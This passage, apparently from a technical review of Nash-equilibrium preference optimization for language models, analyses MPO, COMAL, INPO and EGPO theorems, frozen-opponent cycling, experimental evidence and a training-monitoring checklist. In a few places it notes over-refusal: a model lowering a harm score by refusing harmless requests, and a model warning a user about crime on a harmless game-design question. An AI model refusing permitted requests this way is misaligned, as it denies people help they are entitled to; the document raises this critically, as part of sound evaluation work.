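INPO was slightly better at the default setting, while DENPO was much better with long steps. Nan and colleagues describe the rows as different step sizes, but the rows also differ in other ways. The magnet's exponent, α/λ, is 1/3 in the first row and 2/3 in the others, and the temperature falls in the last two. DENPO also adds exploration and the stabilizing likelihood term, so its advantage at long steps may come more from stability than from finding rare good responses.

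### Methods without a separate magnet

Iterative IPO and self-play preference optimization (SPPO) penalize distance only from the current policy. Liu and colleagues show that exact iterative IPO is multiplicative weights, and that SPPO closely approximates multiplicative weights in their test game. Either method could serve as the inner step of COMAL if it used the regularized game's payoffs.

A KL penalty in the stated objective doesn't guarantee a magnet in the update. In the framework of Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, each policy competes against a group of others while a KL penalty keeps it near a reference. However, the update they analyze is

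πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [ geometric mean of the opponents' policies ](y) · exp( η × average win rate of y against them ).

This formula doesn't include the reference or its penalty weight τ, though training may start from the reference. If all the policies are identical, the update reduces to plain multiplicative weights. The convergence guarantee therefore covers only the average policy, with an error of order 1/√T.

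Wu and colleagues also use older versions of the policy as opponents. These resemble a trailing magnet, except that they also supply the payoffs. In a linear approximation with the last two versions weighted equally, the squared error still grows at every update, at about six tenths of the rate for plain mirror descent. The pairwise loss is also worth checking before implementation, because its target of 1/(2η) is carried over from INPO, which uses the inverse convention for η. The update above uses η as an ordinary step size, so the matching target is η/2.

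Other methods stabilize self-play by changing the update step. Chen and colleagues use optimistic multiplicative weights without a magnet, while EGPO keeps a fixed magnet and adds an extragradient step.

The table compares the methods by what their updates contain. The last column gives the intended target, which a practical run may not reach.

| Method | Magnet | Opponent | Does the magnet move? | Target equilibrium |
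|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Reference policy | Mixture of current policy and magnet | No | Regularized |
| INPO | Reference policy | Current policy | No | Regularized |
| ENPO | Reference policy | Current policy, with an explorer choosing extra responses | No | Regularized |
| COMAL | Latest saved policy | Current policy | Yes, after each inner loop | Nash |
| MPO | Latest saved policy | The magnet itself | Yes, periodically | Nash |
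| Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization | None in the analyzed update | A group of policies | Not applicable | Nash, for the average policy |

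## Checking which guarantee a training run has

Wang and colleagues claim that MPO's last policy converges to the Nash equilibrium of the original preference game, and that it converges at a linear rate. A theorem supports each claim, but the two theorems concern different sequences of policies, and the published training loop doesn't meet the conditions of either.

### What MPO's theorems cover

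| Theorem | What converges | Limit | Rate | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | The policy, while the magnet stands still | Regularized equilibrium | Linear | Payoffs against the current policy |
| 3.4 | Successive magnets | Nash equilibrium | None given | An exact solution of every regularized game |
| 3.7 | Magnets replaced every T updates | Nash equilibrium | None given | T goes to infinity |
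| F.4 | Duality gap after N replacements | Zero | 1/√N | A smooth mirror map |

The linear-rate result applies to the inner loop and restates the theorem of Sokota and colleagues. The rate describes how fast the last policy approaches the regularized equilibrium, whereas the 1/√k rate of plain mirror descent describes how fast the average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues call the linear rate much faster, but that comparison is between rates of convergence to different points. In the three-response game with a uniform magnet and α = 0.2, the regularized equilibrium has an exploitability of 0.047.

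An appendix to the MPO paper adds that the duality gap of the regularized game also shrinks linearly, with half the exponent. The duality gap of the original game generally stays above zero while the magnet is fixed.

In some runs, the published step sizes also start above the theorem's limit. For a preference game, the rule η ≤ α/L² limits the step size to 4α, which is 0.8 at the temperature used in the safety experiments. The schedule starts at η = 1 and stays above 0.8 for the first fifth of the run. Steps above the limit often work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

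Theorem 3.4 shows that the outer loop converges, but it doesn't give a rate. The proof is by contradiction. If the magnets always stayed at least some distance b from equilibrium, each exact solution would make at least some minimum amount of progress, and enough repetitions would bring the magnet closer than b. The proof gives no rate because this minimum depends on b and its value is not derived.

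The minimum is guaranteed to be positive only if the policies stay away from the boundary, where some response has zero probability and can never regain any. An equilibrium that gives every response positive probability ensures this. Liu and colleagues state that assumption for COMAL, but Wang and colleagues omit it. The supporting lemma in the MPO paper also reverses the direction of the KL divergence used in the regularized game. This error is harmless because a later lemma in the same appendix proves the inequality in the correct direction.

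Theorem 3.7 is closer to practice because it covers replacing the magnet after a set number of updates. But in its proof that number goes to infinity, which again means solving each game exactly, as Liu and colleagues point out. Some condition on the number of updates between replacements is necessary, since replacing the magnet every three updates drove the policy away from equilibrium in the three-response game.

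Theorem F.4 is the only guarantee with a convergence rate for the original game. It requires a smooth mirror map, meaning one whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. Negative entropy, the mirror map behind the KL divergence, isn't smooth, because its gradient contains ln π(y), which changes ever faster as π(y) approaches zero. The proof uses squared distance instead, while MPO uses KL. Keeping every probability above a fixed minimum would restore smoothness, but the smoothness constant would be the inverse of that minimum. If the minimum were low enough to allow a response with a log-probability of −300, the constant would be about 10¹³⁰.

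The proof of F.4 also requires the inner loop's error to shrink as a power of N, so the length of the loops must grow as ln N. Even where the theorem applies, a bound of order 1/√N with an unknown constant guarantees little for a run with three or four replacements.

Later papers can repeat such a rate without its conditions. In their comparison of methods, Chen and colleagues, who analyzed optimistic multiplicative weights, report that MPO's last policy reaches a duality gap of δ in about 1/δ² steps, ignoring logarithms. This agrees with F.4, so it is also restricted to squared distance. Liu and colleagues note that a fixed magnet with α proportional to δ achieves a rate of the same order. Their argument covers KL, but it applies to a run that never replaces its magnet, and MPO does replace it.

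### More than one equilibrium

Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium need not be unique, as Kuhn poker showed, although Wang and colleagues call it unique. Their appendix proves uniqueness only for the regularized game, where the penalty makes the key inequality strict. In the unregularized game, the inequality can hold with equality at different policies.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, write that general preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. That claim is too strong for payoffs without special structure, but language models do have such structure, because an equilibrium can divide probability among equivalent wordings in any proportion.

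The mistake doesn't invalidate Theorem 3.4, whose proof uses the distance to the nearest equilibrium. It does affect how to interpret results, because two successful runs may end with different policies, so a disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that either run failed. Exploitability is a safer measure than agreement between seeds, since it is zero at every equilibrium.

### What a frozen opponent does to the update

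The choice of opponent is a more serious problem. The linear rate requires both players to update at the same time, which one policy playing its current self achieves in a symmetric game. MPO's pseudocode instead draws the opposing response from the magnet, an old version of the policy, throughout the inner loop. Symmetry justifies storing a single policy for both players, but not leaving the opponent at an old version.

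The effect is easy to calculate if every update is exact. Let q_ρ(y) be the payoff of response y against the magnet, and let uₜ(y) = ln( πₜ(y)/ρ(y) ). The inner loop starts at the magnet, so u₀ = 0. Substituting q_ρ into the closed-form magnetic update gives

uₜ₊₁(y) = [ uₜ(y) + η q_ρ(y) ] / (1 + αη) − constant.

Since q_ρ stays the same throughout the loop, the contributions of the T updates form a geometric series:

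π_T(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( c q_ρ(y) ), with c = (1/α) ( 1 − (1 + αη)^(−T) ).

This is one multiplicative weights update from the magnet, with step size c. The next inner loop does the same from the new magnet, so the magnets follow plain mirror descent for every interval T. The magnet's pull limits the step to 1/α, but it no longer prevents cycling.

A longer inner loop only increases the step size c. With α = 0.2 and η = 1.25, c is 1 for one update, 3.4 for five and 4.7 for thirteen, and it approaches 5 as updates are added. A step size of 5 reproduces the diverging run of the three-response game. After five replacements, the KL divergence from equilibrium grows from .143 to .392, whereas solving the regularized games exactly reduces it to .042.

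Near the equilibrium, a long inner loop against the current policy divides the KL divergence by 1 + s²/α², where s is the speed at which the game rotates the policy. A long inner loop against the frozen magnet multiplies the divergence by the same factor, which is 1.29 when s = 0.107 and α = 0.2.

The calculation also contradicts a lemma on which Theorem 3.7 depends. The lemma states that, under MPO's own update, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per update. The divergence is .0447 at the uniform magnet, where the policy starts, so it should be at most .0117 after six updates. With a frozen opponent, it is .0130 and has already begun to rise by then. It levels off at .020 because the policy is approaching the best regularized reply to the magnet, (.513, .223, .264), rather than the regularized equilibrium.

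MPO's falling step size doesn't change this conclusion. If η varies within a loop, the power in the formula for c becomes a product of factors 1/(1 + αη), one per update. With α = 0.3 and about 117 iterations per round, as estimated above for the general-purpose run, c would exceed 98 percent of 1/α in every round. An exact version of that run would be equivalent to four multiplicative weights updates with a step size of about 3.3.

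The pseudocode differs from the derivation in one detail. Read literally, it sets the magnet to the policy from the start of the last iteration instead of the policy from the end. The next loop therefore starts one update away from its magnet, and its policy still depends slightly on the old payoffs. With the example's settings, this dependence is negligible after a dozen updates.

The exact version does keep one guarantee, which is the average-policy guarantee that MPO was meant to make unnecessary. If R is the largest difference between two responses' payoffs against the same opponent, the average of the first N magnets has an exploitability of at most

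ln n / (cN) + cR²/8.

In the three-response game, R is 0.6, so at c = 5 the second term alone is 0.225, which is more than the exploitability of uniform play. Raising α to 5 would lower c to 0.2 and the second term to 0.009, but the first term would then take about 550 replacements to fall to 0.01.

### Whether the experiments used a frozen opponent

The derivation describes the published algorithm, but the experiments may have run a different one. The MPO paper links to the public Safe-RLHF code that Wang and colleagues built on, but not to their MPO implementation, so readers can't check which model generated the opposing responses.

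The paper's training objective, pseudocode and text all use the magnet as the opponent. Wang and colleagues describe replacing both at the same time as a way to save memory. They warn that a policy trained against a fixed opponent can overfit to it. To address this, they replace the opponent after each round, but the policy can still overfit within a round.

Liu and colleagues compare COMAL with MPO at some length but don't discuss the frozen opponent. Apart from their objection about exact solutions, they treat MPO as a variant of the same convergent method.

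When the magnet also supplies the opponent, however, a long inner loop converges to the result of exactly one round of IPO. Repeating such rounds gives iterative IPO, which cycled away from the equilibrium in their own test game. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same kind of feedback in IPO, with the learned policy reused as both the sampler and the reference, can cause persistent oscillation or a collapse in the variety of responses. It also identifies conditions under which training is stable.

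### Sampling the opponent from the current policy

The fix is to draw y₂ from πₖ, the policy at the start of the iteration, and use the magnet only for the KL penalty. The payoffs then match those in Sokota and colleagues' theorem. COMAL's inner solver already works this way, and Liu and colleagues prove a linear convergence rate for it with more conservative constants. At α = 0.2, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in KL divergence after about 183 updates, compared with 31 under Sokota and colleagues' theorem.

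The repair adds little overhead. The magnet has to stay in memory for the penalty, and the number of generated responses doesn't change. The main drawback is inconvenience, because the current policy has to generate the opposing responses during training, whereas a frozen opponent's responses can all be generated before the round begins.

Drawing both responses from the policy in training also saves some computation, because each comparison can serve as a training example for both. The policy is playing itself, so the average preference is exactly one half and the constant 1/2 is an accurate baseline. Using this constant instead of the greedy response would cut generation from 22,500 to 15,000 responses in a round of 7,500 prompts, though the greedy baseline may still give less noisy gradients.

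A compromise is to refresh the opponent several times while the magnet stands still. In a linear approximation around the regularized equilibrium, M updates against a frozen copy of the policy multiply the KL divergence by

r^(2M) + (s/α)² (1 − r^M)², with r = 1/(1 + αη).

This factor is below one for every M if α is greater than s. In the three-response game with a uniform magnet, s is about 0.125. With α = 0.2, η = 1.25 and a new opponent every ten updates, a thousandfold reduction takes about 61 updates, compared with 16 against the current policy. So a somewhat outdated opponent is tolerable. The cycling comes from always replacing the opponent and the magnet at the same time.

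### When freezing the opponent does little harm

Freezing the opponent makes no difference if the payoff of y against z is a difference of scores, u(y) − u(z). Changing the opponent then adds the same constant to every response's payoff, and rescaling removes it. Real win rates can't fit this form exactly over a wide range of scores, but may come close when the responses are of similar quality.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, freezing changes how fast training converges but not what it converges to. The highest-scoring response has a better win rate than any other response against every opponent, so its probability relative to each of the others rises at every replacement, whatever the value of c. The same holds for preferences with cycles, as long as one response has this advantage over all the others.

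A short run may also end before the drift does much damage. In the three-response game, two long inner loops against a frozen opponent lower exploitability from .100 to .046, even though the policy moves away from equilibrium in KL divergence. Training against the current policy instead would lower exploitability to .023. MPO's published runs have only three or four rounds, so steady improvement is compatible with either a frozen opponent or the current policy as opponent.

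Networks that change very little during training are safer for a similar reason. If training covers only a small part of the distance to the exact solution, the effective c is small. The drift per replacement is roughly proportional to c², while useful progress is proportional to c.

A direct test is to score a set of responses twice, once against samples from the magnet and once against samples from the current policy. If every win rate shifts by about the same amount, freezing the opponent has changed little. The choice of opponent does matter in the example, where switching the opponent from the magnet to the current policy after the first frozen loop raises C's payoff by .040 and lowers B's by .086.

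### A checklist for a training run

The opponent and the magnet determine which guarantee is available. The table assumes exact payoffs and exact updates:

| Opponent | Magnet | What the theory supports |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Fixed | The last policy converges linearly to the regularized equilibrium |
| Current policy | Replaced after long enough inner loops | The last policy converges to a Nash equilibrium if one uses every response |
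| Current policy | Replaced too early | No guarantee, and the policy may move away |
| The magnet | Fixed | The last policy converges to the best regularized reply to the magnet |
| The magnet | Replaced together with the opponent | Only the average of the magnets approaches equilibrium, and only if c is small |

Four checks show where a run belongs and how far it departs from these ideal conditions.

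1. **Opponent.** Find the line of code that generates the second response and see which weights it loads. If they are the weights used in the KL penalty, the opponent is the magnet. In methods that train on stored pairs, the opponent is whichever policy wrote the responses, so the age of the data matters as well.

2. **Magnet.** Find out when the program copies new weights into the reference model. If it never does, the target is a regularized equilibrium, and the report of the run should state α and the starting model. If it copies them before every update, there is no magnet. For anything in between, look for the interval in updates and for a reason to think it is long enough.

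3. **Payoffs.** The theorems use the exact average payoff of every response. A run that estimates payoffs from one comparison per response has no linear guarantee, even with the right opponent. Check also that the judge's probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one, and whether the program trains only on selected responses.

4. **Stopping rule.** A fixed number of iterations doesn't show that an inner loop has finished. The log-ratio condition used above to compare methods provides a test on sampled responses to the same prompt. With α = 0.2, the difference between two responses' values of ln(π/ρ) should be 5 times the difference between their payoffs against the current policy. After the first frozen loop in the example, the ratio is 3.9 for A and B but 1.0 for C and B. Measured against the magnet it is 5 for both pairs, which reveals the frozen opponent. With a judge that only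 names a winner, the test needs about a hundred comparisons per response to bring the standard error of each win rate down to .05.

The stopping rule also includes the choice of checkpoint. A last-iterate theorem applies to the policy at the end of training. If the developers saved many checkpoints and released the one with the best validation score, the evidence for that model is its validation score, and the theorem doesn't add to that evidence.

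## Judging the experimental evidence on language models

Wang and colleagues report large safety gains for MPO on a small model and slight gains on general benchmarks for a larger one. These results show that the training loop can improve a model's answers, but they are weak evidence for the game theory behind it because none of them measures exploitability or distance from equilibrium. Each new magnet also lets the model move farther from its starting point, which could produce the same gains.

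### Safety tuning on Gemma-2B

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma-2B on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They then ran MPO separately on the two safety datasets, using a third of the prompts in each round. A run without self-play used the same total number of prompts.

A public cost model from the Safe RLHF project scored the harmfulness of the responses, with lower scores meaning safer answers. GPT-4o also compared each model's answers with those of the starting model:

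| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost, HH-Harmless | GPT-4o wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – | – | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The cost fell in every round on both datasets. The cost model played no part in training, so the gain isn't just an artifact of the preference model used there. The two models may still make some of the same errors, because the preference model's training data included PKU safety comparisons. A low cost also doesn't show that an answer is useful, since a model can lower its cost by refusing harmless requests. GPT-4o's instructions mentioned helpfulness but gave priority to harmlessness.

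The GPT-4o percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, apart from one rounding difference. If the test had 83 questions, wins rose from 43 in the first round to 66 in the third, which is well beyond sampling error. The gain from the second round to the third was only eight wins, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the run without self-play that a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to it. The results also fit a simpler explanation. If that run kept the starting model as both opponent and magnet, it had the same target as the first round of MPO. It ended close to the first round's cost on both datasets, despite using three times as many prompts. GPT-4o judged more than half of its answers equal to the starting model's, which would be expected if the magnet had kept it close to that model. Showing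 overfitting would require testing the model against other opponents and finding that its advantage disappears.

### Benchmarks on Llama-3-8B

For the larger model, Wang and colleagues used Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a set of six tests with fixed correct answers:

| Test | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 41.63 | 41.61 | 42.97 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 48.54 | 50.72 | 51.38 |
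| Math Hard | 4.87 | 5.02 | 5.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.95 | 30.12 | 30.54 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 42.32 | 42.25 | 40.87 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 32.64 | 32.79 | 32.85 |
| Average | 33.16 | 33.75 | 33.95 |

The average rose by 0.79 points, with 0.59 gained in the first round, before any magnet replacement, and 0.20 over the remaining three. The MuSR score fell by 1.45 points, but the benchmark has only 756 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The table is reasonable evidence that preference training did little damage to general ability. It provides almost no evidence about convergence, because a policy can be far from a preference equilibrium without losing any knowledge of science.

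On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that matches real user queries with existing test questions, the overall score rose in each round. Scores for programming and physical common sense improved most, while the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell slightly. Wang and colleagues chose MixEval-Hard partly because its scores correlate at 0.96 with human rankings of chatbots. That correlation is across different models, so it doesn't establish that a small change in one model's score reflects a change in human preference.

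MPO also beat PPO and iterative DPO on MixEval-Hard. All three methods started from the same model, and the reward model for PPO and DPO was trained on the same data as MPO's preference model. The reward model and preference model had similar accuracy on RewardBench, so a better preference model is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But PPO and DPO mostly ran with default settings, and iterative DPO did better with eight sampled responses to choose from than with four. The comparison supports MPO as a training recipe, but neither baseline is designed to find an equilibrium, so it can't show whether MPO is better than other ways of solving the preference game.

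### Three changes to the method

Wang and colleagues also changed parts of MPO to see which mattered. Keeping the magnet fixed throughout training gave clearly worse results. They take this as confirmation of the theory, since a fixed magnet leads only to the regularized equilibrium. Results also got worse when PPO-style clipping replaced the KL penalty for moving away from the current policy.

The third variant, MPO-RT, subtracts the magnet penalty from the reward. Its costs on PKU-SafeRLHF after the three rounds were 4.36, 0.83 and −4.81, so it finished only slightly ahead of the run without self-play. Its temperature was 0.02 instead of 0.2, which in principle allows much more movement, yet its cost was higher than MPO's after every round. The temperature setting is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved, and any argument about movement needs a direct measurement of KL divergence.

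### A weaker pull allows the same movement

The fixed-magnet ablation changes two things at once. Replacing the magnet removes the bias toward the starting model, which is its purpose in the theory, but also weakens the overall restraint on the policy.

This is easiest to see when preferences come from scores, so that the payoff of y against z is u(y) − u(z). Solving one regularized game from the starting model ρ gives a policy proportional to ρ(y) exp(u(y)/α). If this policy becomes the magnet, the next solution is proportional to ρ(y) exp(2u(y)/α). After N rounds the policy is

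π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( N u(y)/α ),

which is also the solution with a fixed magnet and temperature α/N. Three rounds at α = 0.2 are therefore equivalent to one long run at α = 0.067, and four rounds at α = 0.3 to one at α = 0.075. These preferences have no cycles, so self-play has nothing to stabilize, but replacing the magnet would still beat a fixed magnet at the original temperature if higher scores meant better answers.

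With cyclic preferences the two approaches differ, though at first the difference favors the fixed magnet. The table gives the exploitability of exact solutions in the three-response game, with every policy playing its current self:

| Rounds N | Magnet replaced each round, α = 0.2 | Fixed uniform magnet, α = 0.2/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .047 | .047 |
| 3 | .028 | .015 |
| 5 | .020 | .012 |
| 8 | .050 | .008 |
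| 40 | at most .001 | .002 |

With the replaced magnet, exploitability rises and falls, and replacing it helps only in a long run. At three or four rounds, the length of MPO's experiments, a weaker fixed magnet would do better in this game. It would need smaller steps and more updates, but the ablation should have included it.

Extra movement helps only while the judge remains reliable and training stays stable. When Nan and colleagues ran INPO with its weakest pull and longest step, the model scored lower than it had at the start on all four measures in every training run. Its average win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 36.4 to 17.7 percent.

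### An outside test of MPO

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* tests MPO against other methods that aim for an equilibrium, a comparison missing from the MPO paper. Wang and colleagues provided their unpublished code, which was written for Bradley–Terry reward models, and the EGPO team had to modify it to handle general preferences. The published MPO experiments may have used a different version, but this is another reason to want the original code. A frozen opponent does little harm under Bradley–Terry preferences, so the choice of judge affects what the MPO experiments can show.

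The test used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and a temperature of 0.1 for every method. Each method made ten passes through the prompts, with training responses limited to 64 tokens. The win rates against the starting model, in percent, were:

| Passes | MPO | Nash-MD | EGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 57.2 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| 6 | 58.5 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
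| 7 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| 8 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| 10 | 66.3 | 72.9 | 75.2 |

MPO barely changed for six passes, jumped by 13 points on the seventh and then declined. A magnet replacement could cause such a jump, since the policy would have settled near the old magnet and then become free to move. The paper doesn't report when replacements happened, so this is a guess. The decline matters because the main claim about MPO concerns its last policy.

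The head-to-head comparisons used the two checkpoints from each method that did best against the starting model, so they leave out most of MPO's decline. EGPO won 50.6 to 53.1 percent of comparisons with MPO, and MPO won 50.8 to 53.6 percent against Nash-MD. These margins are small for a test of 100 prompts, even with ten responses to each. If the true win rate had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, that variation alone would give a standard error of two points.

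The EGPO paper describes the preferences as non-transitive because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the starting model. However, both methods beat the starting model, and all six methods in the comparison fall into a single order, with EGPO first and MPO second, so there is no cycle. The results therefore don't test how the methods handle cyclic preferences among good policies.

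Implementation had a larger effect than the choice between these algorithms. Nash-MD reached 72.9 percent with a loss based on pairs of responses, but a policy-gradient version of the same method never exceeded 55.2 percent. MPO also relies on policy gradients, so its results may depend as much on the optimizer as on the magnet.

The strongest opponent in such a pool gives a lower bound on exploitability. EGPO's eighth checkpoint won 52.1 percent against MPO's seventh, so MPO's exploitability is at least about .021, subject to sampling error. The true value may be much higher, because nobody trained an opponent to beat MPO. The same preference model judged answers in both training and testing, so the comparison couldn't detect answers that exploit that model's mistakes.

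Other evidence comes from related methods. The COMAL experiment described earlier tested a replaced magnet with a different inner solver. Nan and colleagues compared their method with INPO but not with MPO.

### What to monitor during training

Five measurements would cover the failures discussed so far:

| Measurement | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Win rate against every saved checkpoint | The newest policy loses to an older one |
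| Win rate of an opponent trained against the final policy | The opponent wins well over half the time |
| KL divergence from the starting model | It keeps rising while quality stays flat |
| Response length | Win rates rise with length but not at equal length |
| Agreement with a judge not used in training | The training judge reports gains that the other judge doesn't |

**Earlier checkpoints.** A rising win rate against the starting model doesn't rule out cycling. In the plain mirror descent run shown at the beginning, the policy after four updates wins 54.5 percent against the uniform starting policy. The policy after ten updates wins 54.8 percent against the one after four, but only 47.6 percent against the uniform policy. Comparing all pairs of checkpoints reveals this cycle. In language-model training, the starting model is often weak enough for every later checkpoint to beat it, so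 comparisons among later checkpoints matter most. About 2,500 independent comparisons give a win rate a standard error of one percentage point.

Training an opponent against the final policy is the closest practical substitute for measuring exploitability. The evaluator freezes the policy, trains a new model to beat it according to the training judge, and measures the new model's win rate on new prompts. As with the trained opponents in Dark Hex and Goofspiel, the result is a lower bound on how well the best possible opponent would do. An opponent that fails to win is informative only if the same training procedure can beat a policy with a known weakness. It also helps to have a second judge rate the winning responses. If those ratings are poor, the opponent has probably found a flaw in the preference model. The remedy is then a better judge, although the policy is still exploitable in the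 game it was trained on.

KL divergence should be measured from the original starting model, using responses sampled from the current policy and summed over tokens. The divergence from the current magnet returns to nearly zero each time the magnet is replaced, so it doesn't show how far the model has moved in total. Plotting quality against the divergence from the starting model also gives a fairer comparison between methods than plotting it against the number of updates.

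Many judges favor longer answers. GPT-4o's instructions in the MPO safety test included rating the level of detail, which may add to this tendency. Wang and colleagues don't report response lengths. Training can also favor long responses directly if it divides the reward among tokens incorrectly. A simple check is to compute the win rate only on pairs of responses whose lengths differ by less than 10 percent.

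**Another judge.** *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) has a good evaluation procedure. One preference model guides the method, and a separate language model judges the results. The language model sees each pair of answers twice, in both orders. An answer wins only if both verdicts favor it, and any other result is a draw, worth half a win. The MPO safety evaluation instead relied on an instruction to GPT-4o to ignore the order of the answers, which is a weaker safeguard. Some disagreement between the preference model and the language model is normal, but a decline in agreement is a warning sign, so agreement should be tracked from the first checkpoint.

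Judging the models requires reading their responses as well as comparing these numbers. In one prompt from the EGPO comparison, a user asks how to design the escape methods in a game about robbing a convenience store. MPO's model outlined the game mechanics, whereas EGPO's warned that the player would be committing a crime. A safety judge may prefer the warning, but the user asked a harmless question about game design.

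### An experiment to separate the explanations

Testing the theory requires a game in which a language model does the learning and exploitability can be calculated exactly. One way is to give the model a prompt with 16 prepared answers, each labeled with a letter, and have it reply with the letter of the answer it chooses. Its policy is the probability it assigns to each letter. Filling in the payoff table for every prompt requires judging each pair of answers in both orders, which takes 48,000 judgments for 200 prompts.

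For half of the prompts, the judge's preferences should contain a cycle among the top answers. For the other half, one answer should beat all the others. Four versions of training would then separate the effects of movement, magnet replacement and the frozen opponent:

| Version | Magnet | Opponent | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Starting model | Current policy | 0.2 |
| Weaker fixed | Starting model | Current policy | Lowered until its KL from the starting model matches the "replaced" version |
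| Replaced | Replaced every round | Current policy | 0.2 |
| Published MPO | Replaced every round | The magnet | 0.2 |

If extra movement explains the gain, the weaker fixed magnet should do as well as the replaced magnet on both kinds of prompt. If replacement helps the model reach an equilibrium, the replaced magnet should become less exploitable on the cyclic prompts but have no particular advantage on the others. If the frozen opponent causes cycling, the published version should start losing to its own earlier checkpoints, but only on the cyclic prompts. The runs need to be long, perhaps 40 rounds, because the weaker fixed magnet was still well ahead after eight rounds in the three-response game.

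The next test would use ordinary text generation, with the same four versions and the five measurements above. Total KL should again match between the weaker fixed and replaced versions, this time at several points during training. Each version would need several runs, because the standard deviation between repeated runs in Nan and colleagues' experiments was often two to three percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. If it is 2.5 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 2 points with three runs per version and 1.1 points with ten.
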